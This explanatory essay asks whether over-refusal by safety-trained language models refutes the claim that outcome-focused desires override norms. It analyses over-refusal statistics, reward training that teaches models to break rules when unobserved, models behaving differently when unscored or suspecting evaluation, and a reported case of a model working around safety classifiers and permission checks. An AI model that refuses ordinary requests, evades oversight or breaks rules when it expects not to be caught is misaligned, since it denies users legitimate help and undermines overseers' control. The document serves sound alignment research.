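# Drift toward rigid rule-following: does it refute the claim that outcome-focused desires win?

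## The claim that outcome-focused desires win, and what would count against it

Consequentialist dominance is the claim that in an agent that cares about both outcomes and following norms, over time the desires about outcomes tend to override the desires to follow norms. The claim comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It matters because many safety plans depend on norms. A developer trains a model to be honest, refuse certain requests and let people shut it down, and hopes these dispositions last as the model becomes more capable. They will not last if desires about outcomes generally override them.

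Some well-known patterns seem to contradict the claim that outcome-focused desires win. Language models trained for safety sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word ritualism for following prescribed procedures after losing sight of their goal, as officials in a bureaucracy may do. In ethics, J. J. C. Smart accused people of rule worship if they keep a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. In each case, a rule seems to have gained influence relative to its purpose. Whether these cases refute consequentialist dominance depends on how strong that claim is and whether the rule has really gained influence in this way.

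### Two kinds of desire

A consequentialist desire is a desire about how the world ends up, and an agent acting on it ranks actions by their expected results. A norm-following desire is a desire to act in a certain way or keep a rule, regardless of the results. "Desire" here means whatever in an agent leads it to choose one action over another, and implies nothing about feelings.

A customer queuing at an ice cream window wants an ice cream, and any way of getting one satisfies that desire. The customer also wants not to push in, which is a desire about the customer's own conduct. Waiting nearly always serves both desires. A conflict case arises if the next person in line has left to take a phone call and the server is idle. Stepping forward would then give the better outcome, but it would break the rule "never pass anyone in the queue". A customer who keeps waiting is following the rule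 rigidly, because a queue exists to share out the server's time fairly and nobody is using that time. A customer who has drifted the other way, toward the desire for ice cream, queues only while somebody is watching.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses a similar scene to show why norm-following desires need explaining. An agent with no social instincts that sees a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream. It will want to queue only as a means to ice cream that it already wanted. Most people who watch Ahmed also pick up some inclination to do as others do.

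Both kinds of desire can sit in one agent. In Byrnes's earlier essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) there is a sketch of such an agent, a machine that makes paperclips. It scores each plan *p* for how well the plan fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and again for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. Call these scores O(*p*) and N(*p*). Byrnes suggests combining them by a weighted average or something more complicated, and the simplest version is

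V(*p*) = *a*·O(*p*) + *b*·N(*p*).

In a conflict case, plan *p* has the better outcome and plan *q* keeps the norm. The agent keeps the norm only if *b*·[N(*q*) − N(*p*)] exceeds *a*·[O(*p*) − O(*q*)]. So its behavior can drift because the weights *a* and *b* change, or because it interprets the norm differently while the weights stay the same. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example of the second, in which "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". After this change, the agent gives the norm as much weight as before, but it lies when it expects not to be caught. An agent can become more rigid in the same two ways, by giving the norm more weight or by counting more and more harmless conduct as a breach.

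The two kinds of desire are not always easy to tell apart. Byrnes treats "the humans will remain in control" as a non-consequentialist desire because it concerns what happens all along the way. An agent that cared only about humans *ending up* in control could take over now and hand power back later. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* would still call the desire for humans to remain in control consequentialist, since the agent chooses what to do mainly by looking at consequences. The clearest norm-following desires are about the agent's own conduct, such as not lying or not cutting in line.

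Consequentialist desires also differ from consequentialism in ethics. In *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) use "consequentialism" for moral theories on which the goodness of outcomes alone determines the moral status of acts. Whether a person believes such a theory doesn't determine whether they can bring themselves to push into a queue. Nye, Plunkett and Ku also describe indirect versions, which judge acts by the outcomes of something else, such as everyone's accepting a set of rules. An agent that reasoned this way could keep a rule strictly because it expected strict rules to work out better, in which case its strictness would serve a desire about outcomes.

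An agent drifts when the desire or rule that decides its conduct gradually gives way to another. This happens on at least four timescales. During training, rewards, penalties and examples alter the model. During a long task, the model usually stays the same, but the growing record of its work can crowd out the original instructions. An agent that reflects on its desires may revise them or build a successor with different ones. Over an institution's life, procedures outlast the people who knew what they were for. These mechanisms have little in common, so a finding on one timescale is weak evidence about the others.

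### Three arguments for dominance, and the replies

In part of *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues against a claim related to the dominance claim, that a superintelligent AI would by default be a pure consequentialist with no other desires. The essay attributes this expectation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. After commenters disputed the attribution, Byrnes added a note inviting readers to ask instead why *someone* might expect it. Byrnes does strongly expect superintelligence to have some consequentialist desires, and disagrees only about whether other desires can persist alongside them.

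Purity is a stronger condition than dominance. An agent could use its norms to settle every choice between equally good outcomes, but follow its consequentialist desires whenever the two conflict. Those desires would dominate, although the agent would not be a pure consequentialist. So even where Byrnes's replies succeed against purity, they may not succeed against dominance.

The external competition argument holds that the future will belong to purely consequentialist AIs, because they will outcompete AIs that also care about norms. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), an essay that proposes training AIs toward virtues such as integrity, argues that an AI committed to playing fair is at a disadvantage against one that will do whatever its goals require. Byrnes does not find the argument strong. The main reason is that Byrnes expects a single AI to end up in control, with no rivals.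 An AI would need to be consequentialist enough to gain that control, but not purely consequentialist. Byrnes remarks that John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, yet an AI equal to a million very fast copies of him could keep any other AI from ever coming into existence.

That reply depends on its forecast being right. In a world with many AIs of similar strength, the external competition argument regains some force, and *Consequentialism & corrigibility* already grants that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than an AI that also cares about human control. But such competition changes which agents survive, without necessarily changing any agent's desires. A scrupulous firm, for example, can go bankrupt without giving up its scruples. The argument therefore supports a claim about populations, and bears on a single agent's drift only where competition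 also pushes that agent to change.

The internal competition argument moves the contest inside one mind. When an agent with mixed desires reflects, its consequentialist desires will squash the rest. Byrnes thinks this is "probably wrong, or at least overstated", while admitting some uncertainty, and objects to two common ways of putting it. Some people speak of "optimization pressure" as though it were a force acting on the agent from outside. On Byrnes's view any such pressure comes from what the agent wants, including which methods it wants to use. Others picture norms as rules that the agent obeys grudgingly. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a norm-following desire too, and will put real intelligence and creativity into it. (Critics in the comments answered that such desires still invite a search for loopholes and do not pass easily to successors.)

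Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, offers a more concrete mechanism in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*. He calls pursuing different goals in different contexts "an unstable state". A person who drops everything at the sight of ice cream is worse at every other project, will notice this, and will try to correct it. Gillen infers that agents will very likely end up with one fixed goal across all contexts, though it is less clear when this will happen or how hard the inconsistencies are to remove. The example works because the person regards the distraction as a nuisance. A commitment to honesty may also greatly hinder a person's other projects, but an honest person does not usually regard it as a malfunction. Gillen's mechanism therefore applies to norm-following desires only if reflection leads agents to see those desires as nuisances too.

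Byrnes takes the training argument most seriously. Training selects models that earn high reward. In the limit, the models with the highest reward are those that explicitly pursue it, by whatever means, and better training methods will bring real models closer to that limit. Byrnes replies that this depends on the details of training. For the kind of AI that Byrnes studies, which would learn much as a brain does, the argument points to "something real and scary", because of the reward functions that engineers normally use. (A reward function is the rule that turns a model's behavior into a score.)

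Byrnes (2025) calls these reward functions "behaviorist" because they depend only on what an outside observer could see, namely the system's actions and the state of the world. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* explains how they would gradually weaken a learned rule. Because no grader catches every breach, training reinforces "follow rules unless we can get away with it" consistently but "follow rules" only inconsistently.

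Suppose that breaking a rule gains a model 1 point, that graders catch a fraction *c* of breaches, and that each caught breach loses the model 10 points. A model that always keeps the rule gains nothing, while one that can tell which breaches the graders will catch, and commits only the others, gains an average of 1 − *c* points per opportunity. This gain is positive unless the graders catch every breach, and raising the penalty to 1,000 points doesn't change it. To the objection that "follow rules" is a simpler lesson and so more likely to be learned, Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, already produces lessons with exceptions. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

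Byrnes's proposed solution is a reward function that also responds to what goes on inside the agent. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) cites human social instincts as apparent proof that reward functions can produce agents that are not ruthless. Byrnes's candidate for the human case is "Approval Reward", but Byrnes acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine. The human example shows that the training argument has an exception, but not that engineers will find it.

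In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Eli Tyre gives a version of the training argument that doesn't assume a limiting case or a perfect maximizer. Suppose a developer installs fixed constraints in a model while also training it to accomplish goals. Wherever the two conflict, the model gets more reward by getting around the constraint, so every round of training gives it a small incentive to do so. Current systems are reinforced for behavioral outcomes. If consequentialist desires serve those outcomes better than norm-following ones do, training will gradually push an agent with both kinds of desires toward consequentialist goals.

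The argument depends on that "if", which Tyre wrote as a question. The premise is plausible where graders score results, as when a model gains points for writing code that passes its tests or for closing sales. Where graders score conduct, and mark down any answer that comes near a forbidden topic, the same small nudges favor the rule. Tyre's mechanism is a reason to expect drift toward outcomes when the training signal scores results, but by itself it gives desires about outcomes no advantage that would last if the signal changed.

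Other work describes a possible advantage that depends less on the particular signal. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favors models that reason about how to get reward over models that just behave in ways that happen to earn it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a reason: a single goal that applies in all contexts is reinforced in more circumstances than a narrow habit is. But a rule can also be broad. "Never deceive anyone" applies in as many contexts as "get a high score", although following it isn't guaranteed to be rewarded in each of them.

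Training also stops, so a pressure that would win in the long run may not have time to. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) discusses deliberately ending or limiting the updates to an agent's desires. Byrnes thinks that ending them all at once is too crude, and that more selective limits would help prevent the agent from exploiting badly written reward functions but would create other problems, including that the result depends on the path learning took. If an agent's desires stop updating, the training argument predicts which way they will have moved but not how far.

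### How strong is the claim?

*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* records Scott Alexander, a writer on AI and psychiatry, asking Yudkowsky whether the fear that AIs trained not to steal will merely learn not to get caught means "we can't be sure they won't do this" or that it is "overwhelmingly likely". Alexander also asked why AIs would fail to internalize prohibitions when most children manage it. If the fear is only that nobody can rule the outcome out, no counterexample could refute it. Consequentialist dominance is a stronger claim, and people can mean it at three strengths.

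If read as a universal law, the claim is that in every agent with both kinds of desire, the consequentialist ones come to override the others. One counterexample would refute this. Byrnes's remark that no human is a pure consequentialist does not quite provide one, because a person may keep many norms even as those norms erode over a lifetime, one conflict at a time. None of the three arguments depends on a universal law, and this is the least interesting version of the claim to refute.

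Read as a default, the claim describes what usually happens when nobody takes special steps to prevent it. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* uses "by default" in this way, to mean without techniques that nobody has yet invented. A single contrary case shows only that the default has exceptions, and a case in which designers worked hard to protect a rule shows even less. Overturning the default requires evidence of how often each outcome occurs. If ordinary training usually made mixed agents more rigid, the default would be the opposite. A single case can still be informative if it reveals a cause that is present in most training runs, because we should then expect many more cases like it.

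In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different ends will want some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Gallow finds that even if one picks an agent's desires at random, rationality biases it toward certain choices, including choices that preserve its desires. This bias is an example of the kind of evidence that could support a default, and it is compatible with any number of agents choosing otherwise.

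At its third strength, the claim is that sufficiently capable agents will let outcomes decide, whatever weaker agents do. Byrnes's 2026 essay argues for something close to this. An AI that founds companies or invents sciences cannot be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes sees only two explanations for its success that work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, and takes on their lack of ruthlessness along with their skill, or it wants certain results and searches for actions that bring them about. Byrnes argues that an AI must rely on this search to go far beyond what humans have already done. A commenter objected that a system that begins as an imitator might keep human-like goals as it grows more consequentialist. Byrnes's argument also shows at most that very capable agents need strong consequentialist desires, and Byrnes holds in *Foom & Doom 2* that other desires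 can coexist with them.

Rigid rule-following in a present-day system cannot refute the claim that outcome-focused desires win in the limit of capability, since a defender can always say that the system is not capable enough yet. The claim is not empty, though, because trends are evidence about it. It would count against the claim if rigidity persisted or grew as models became more capable, while fading rigidity would fit it.

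Arguments about AI risk tend to shift between stronger and weaker versions of a claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the argument that AIs will disempower humanity needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that the leading defenses do not establish a version strong enough. A critic can make the opposite shift by citing one over-cautious chatbot, which could at best refute the claim that outcome-focused desires always win, and concluding that they do not win even by default.

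### What a counterexample needs

A case of rigid rule-following counts as a genuine counterexample if it passes four tests:

1. The agent held both kinds of desire.
2. The rule gained weight in conflict cases.
3. The rigidity is not itself the pursuit of another outcome, such as avoiding blame.
4. The rigidity would survive greater capability.

Dominance is a claim about mixed agents, which care about both the outcome and the rule, so an agent that never cared about the outcome is not evidence for or against it. A turnstile follows its rule perfectly, and so does a customer who waits in an ice cream queue only for the company, but neither wants ice cream. An agent shows that it cares about the outcome if, when no rule forbids it, it works toward that outcome and changes its methods when they fail.

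Showing that a rule has gained weight requires comparing the agent's behavior over time in situations where the rule conflicts with its desires about outcomes. Byrnes warns against inferring too much from good behavior that serves the agent's interests. An agent that follows norms in the 95% of situations where doing so serves its interests need not follow them in the other 5%. Only that 5% contains the conflict cases, so overall compliance could rise without any change in the balance between the desires. A rule that keeps the same weight is also evidence against the universal law, but weaker evidence than a rule that gains weight, because a defender can reply that drift toward outcomes has not had time to show.

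The test about other outcomes is the hardest to apply, because an observer can redescribe any behavior as the pursuit of some outcome. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives the example of a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another and then pays again to swap back. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares which pizza arrives, but it makes sense if the customer enjoys making the waiter run. Similarly, a defender of dominance could say that every rule-keeper wants the outcome in which it has kept the rule, and then no case could count against the claim.

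Requiring the defender to name a specific outcome blocks that move, provided the outcome can be identified apart from the rule and following the rule sometimes fails to serve it. An official who refuses to waive a form may be afraid of blame. If so, the official should refuse less often when a superior takes responsibility in writing, or when nobody will ever check. If the refusals are just as frequent, fear of blame does not explain the rigidity. A language model that refuses in order to earn reward should likewise behave differently once it has good evidence that no one is scoring the answer. The test can also count against critics of dominance, because much apparent rule worship may turn out to be a consequentialist desire for safety, a quiet life or a good score.

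The capability test checks whether an agent follows a rule only because it cannot tell when breaking it would bring a better outcome. In the calculation above, a model that cannot tell which breaches graders will catch, and breaks the rule at every opportunity, averages 1 − 10*c* points. Once graders catch more than a tenth of breaches, such a model does better by always keeping the rule. It then looks rigid, but if it could tell the cases apart, the same training would push it toward selective rule-breaking. Similarly, a model may refuse a harmless question because it cannot distinguish it from a dangerous one. Researchers can check for this by supplying the missing information or by comparing weaker and stronger models that had the same training. Rigidity that disappears under either check may still refute the universal law, if it passed the other tests, but it gives no reason to doubt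 that outcome-focused desires win at high capability.

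## Over-refusal in safety-trained language models

A safety-trained model may refuse to answer "how to kill the lights in my room?" only because the question shares a verb with requests for help with a murder. The example comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Developers train models to refuse because some answers would help people do harm. Refusing to explain how to turn off the lights prevents no harm, so a model that does so is following the rule where it doesn't serve its purpose.

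Over-refusal is a convenient case for studying the motive behind rigid rule-following. With a model, unlike a human official, researchers can repeat a request many times, change a few words, and examine what happens inside the model as it answers.

### How researchers measure it

XSTest, the first test built to detect over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories and, for comparison, unsafe prompts with similar wording. It showed that models refuse plainly safe requests when the wording resembles that of unsafe ones. OR-Bench applied the same approach to 80,000 prompts and 32 models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which reviews both tests, reports that OR-Bench found models with stronger safety alignment also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

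A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on dangerous prompts, and a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on harmless ones. Researchers therefore use both kinds and often combine the results in a statistic called Youden's J:

J = (share of dangerous prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused).

The score is 1 for a model that tells the two kinds apart perfectly and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, including one that refuses all of them or none.

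### Measurements in biology and cyber defense

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set share the same task and differ only in the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor (the benign version), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus* (dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends). In May 2026 the researchers sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had a panel of other language models judge which answers were refusals.

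They also wrote 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse. Each asks for a usable procedure to optimize something harmful and gives no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, but their refusal rates on *benign* prompts ranged from 3.0% to 91.5%.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, dual-use vs. benign | J, should-refuse vs. benign |
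|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

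Gemini scores poorly on one version of J and very well on the other. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is the harder test, but it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, even though those prompts retain a legitimate research context. A protein that binds a staphylococcal toxin might be the start of an antidote, so a model with good judgment might not refuse to design one. The should-refuse version avoids this problem, but it is based on only 15 prompts.

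On either version, the spread in results shows that a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. Grok and Gemini refused nearly all the clearly dangerous prompts and fewer than one benign prompt in twenty.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used requests from real work instead of constructed ones. They analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to language models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The models refused 12.2% of these requests, counting vague answers without usable detail as refusals. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% for the rest.

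Saying that the work was authorized increased refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. They refused 50.0% of requests that contained both alarming words and a statement of authorization, compared with 28.7% of those with alarming words alone.

These figures compare different requests, and students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when making sensitive ones. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote refused requests to remove the mention of authorization, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model will sometimes answer a request it previously refused if it gets the same request again. The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, and the effect may not hold for current ones. Anthropic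 found in September 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

### Who is refusing?

In their own reports from 2026, developers mostly describe over-refusal as rare or falling. In July, Anthropic put Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Google DeepMind mentions "low unjustified refusals" in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, which gives scores as changes from the previous model. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, is an exception. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity-related coding tasks, but also over-refused more.

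Outside testers have found much higher rates, partly because they chose subjects where developers are most careful, and partly because the refusals they counted often came from classifiers, separate programs that block risky exchanges, rather than from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two products that run on the same model. It reports that the model itself "rarely over-refused benign requests that discussed sensitive topics". Fable, the version for general use, adds classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers and expected them to keep blocking some benign uses.

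The margin has since narrowed. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

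Filters also account for many of the refusals in biology benchmarks. Wintermute (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and surrounding software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. The most common trigger was a provider's filter that acted before the model began to reason. In RefusalBench, the judges attributed 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a few stock refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning, and caution that their figures describe Anthropic's whole access path, not the model's weights. The same caution applies to the 57% benign refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.8 on Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard.

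A filter of this kind has no desires, so it isn't a mixed agent. Anthropic, which installs it, does have desires, but in this case they concern outcomes. It accepts that the filter will annoy some biologists in exchange for a lower chance of helping somebody make a weapon. The model behind the filter may even work against it. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

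### Three readings of the motive

Some over-refusal comes from the model itself and has at least three possible explanations. On the rule reading, the model has come to value not discussing certain things, and refuses even when it recognizes that a request is harmless. On the cue reading, features that resemble those of harmful requests trigger a refusal, much as a loud noise triggers a flinch. On the caution reading, the model estimates some chance of harm and refuses because a harmful answer would be much worse than a needless refusal. The worse a harmful answer would be relative to a needless refusal, the smaller the chance of harm needed for the model to refuse.

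The readings lead to different predictions:

| Reading | Someone rewords the request in neutral terms | The model gets good evidence that the request is harmless | The model's internal estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Still refuses, if it sees that the rule applies | Still refuses | Low |
| Cue | Usually answers | Little change, or more refusals if the evidence contains a cue | Low |
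| Caution | Little change | Refuses less | Raised |

In the competition data, alarming words went with refusals and honest context did not help, which seems to favor the cue reading, but the cue cannot be a simple blacklist of words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier given only whether a request contained alarming words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used an embedding, a numerical summary of the request's meaning, scored 0.827. So the models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, which is cruder than judging a request's likely effects but more than a reaction to single words.

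The authorization result is also less awkward for the caution reading than it looks. People who try to trick a model often claim to be authorized. By Bayes' rule, a claim of authorization multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by

P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | defender).

If attackers make the claim twice as often as defenders do, it doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, and a cautious model *should* refuse more. The model would misjudge these students, but it would be right to treat an unverifiable claim as a bad sign. Campbell and colleagues similarly suggest that models may have learned to associate such language with attempts to trick them.

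Evidence from biology fits caution better, whether the caution belongs to the model or to the company's policy. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the permissible prompts that more cautious models refused were most often closely related to dangerous knowledge, rather than about truly benign biology. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Both kinds of request involved human proteins without any biosecurity flag, but a design is closer to something a person could use. Weidener and colleagues point out that a filter reacting only to the names of dangerous organisms would not produce this pattern, although they cannot fully exclude a keyword-based explanation.

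GPT-5.5 shows almost the opposite pattern. It refused 57% of requests for structure prediction and 97% of requests for bioinformatics scripts, which the researchers had included as a control because they expected hardly any refusals. It also refused requests involving borderline targets slightly less often than those involving benign ones. This ordering doesn't match a sensible estimate of harm, so caution is not a good explanation for every model's refusals.

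### What interpretability research adds

Researchers could distinguish the caution reading from the other two if they could tell whether a model represents a request as harmful when it refuses. Interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, has made this partly possible.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers called an activation. A researcher can average the activations for harmful requests that the model refuses, and subtract the average for harmless requests that it answers. The result is a direction in the space of activations:

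*r* = mean(refused harmful) − mean(answered harmless).

After scaling *r* to length 1, the researcher can remove it from any activation *h* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, while adding it makes models refuse benign ones (summarized in *Minionese*, 2026). Later work found that a family of directions can have these effects. When Maskey, Dras and Naseem repeated the removal on Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

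So researchers can make a model refuse without changing the request. By itself, this is little evidence about the model's motive, because the same mechanism could produce a refusal whether it began with a principle or a reflex, just as a person uses the same nerves to say "no" in either case.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a representation of harmfulness separate from that of refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the model's reply. At the first point, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the second, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused grouped with harmless requests at the first point and with refused requests at the second.

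To check that the first grouping really concerned harm, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", and "No" was correct for harmless requests. On these requests, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A detector built on the harmfulness signal correctly labeled as harmless between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless prompts that the three models had refused.

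This finding is a serious problem for the caution reading, at least for short everyday prompts like those in XSTest, which supplied the wrongly refused examples. If a high estimate of harm had caused the refusals, it should have been visible in these activations, but the researchers found a low estimate there. The finding fits equally well with a rule valued for itself and with a triggered response.

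Two further results favor the explanation that models refuse in response to a cue, rather than because they value a rule. When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens after the request, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 96.0% to 58.9%. A model that valued the rule would have no reason to apply it less because some formatting was missing, though unfamiliar formatting might disrupt its behavior in general. Maskey and colleagues studied over-refusal on legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as analyzing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about chlorine gas. In the model's internal representations, wrongly refused requests stayed close to answered requests for the same task, and the direction from answered to refused varied between tasks. If the model were applying one general rule against assisting harm, that direction should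 have been more consistent.

The two studies partly disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused prompts end up near correctly refused ones just before the reply, whereas Maskey and colleagues found only partial overlap between the two kinds of refusal (a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 means the same direction). The difference may come from the prompts, since the first study used short questions and the second embedded its content in tasks. All the models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024, so a frontier model of late 2026 may refuse for different reasons.

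### Over-refusal against the four tests

Over-refusal would be a real counterexample to consequentialist dominance only on the rule reading. On the caution reading, the model refuses in order to avoid a bad outcome, so the case fails the test about other outcomes. On the cue reading, the model refuses because its detector is poor. A better detector would remove the refusal without changing the model's desires, so the case fails the capability test.

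The test of mixed desires is the easiest for the models to pass. They help with most requests, and as agents they try another method when one fails, so they have something like a desire for results as well as a disposition to refuse.

Whether the rule has gained weight is less clear. OR-Bench's correlation compares different models rather than tracking one over time. The best evidence of change comes from three successive versions of Claude Opus in RefusalBench. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt moved in the other direction. Refusal of dual-use prompts was already at 100%, so it could not rise. The new refusals of benign prompts are a move toward rigidity in cases where the rule and the better outcome conflict. But the change may have happened in a filter, and even if it happened in the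 model, the rule may now cover more requests without carrying more weight.

A model might also refuse to earn reward. RefusalBench and the competition data cannot settle this, because they compare prompts with one another rather than scored answers with unscored ones. The second comparison is also getting harder to run, because Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated.

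The evidence on capability is mixed. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 4.3%, so more capable models do not automatically over-refuse less. But GPT-5.4 Mini also refused only 10.7% of the prompts that every model should refuse. It was more permissive overall and worse at telling clearly dangerous requests from harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of request, as a model would if it got better at telling them apart. It could not have done so simply by refusing less. OpenAI may also have changed the training, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of two models of different sizes with the same training.

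Kimi K2.6, which refused more than nine in ten prompts at every level of risk, is the most promising candidate for a model that values a rule for itself. A model committed to "do not help design proteins" would behave this way, but so would a model with a very broad refusal trigger, or one behind a filter with such a trigger. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to reword the benign prompts, supply proof that the target is harmless, and check whether the model's activations mark the request as safe. The case would count against the claim that outcome-focused desires win if Kimi kept refusing under these tests, even when it had reason to think nobody was scoring it, and if more capable models with the same training did the same.

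## How penalties for different errors set the direction of drift

An agent that cares only about outcomes may still refuse almost everything, as Kimi K2.6 did with protein-design requests. That would be its best policy if needless refusals barely affected the outcomes it cares about. The best level of caution depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with a harmful answer. When developers build that comparison into rewards and penalties, it helps determine which way training pushes a model.

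### The refusal threshold

Suppose that a request is harmful with probability *p*. Answering a harmful request costs H, refusing a harmless one costs R, and correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of *p*H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)R. Refusing is better when *p*H > (1 − *p*)R, which rearranges to

*p* > R/(R + H).

If the two errors are equally bad (H = R), the threshold is 50%, and the agent should refuse only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad (H = 99R), the threshold is 1%, and the agent should refuse even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

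As R approaches zero, so does the threshold. At R = 0, refusing is never worse than answering, whatever the request. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule that if one choice never brings a larger penalty than a second, whatever the facts, it is optimal never to make the second. A developer who penalized harmful answers but not needless refusals would make refusing everything an optimal policy.

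Elkan also points out that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate. In the example, a bank that refuses a payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate, because it has annoyed a customer. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%.

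Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, expresses thresholds in words. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can do others even if most of the users intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. Refusing at one in 1,000 makes sense only if H is at least 999 times R, while answering when most users intend harm requires H to be less than R. The constitution also says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, so R is always above zero.

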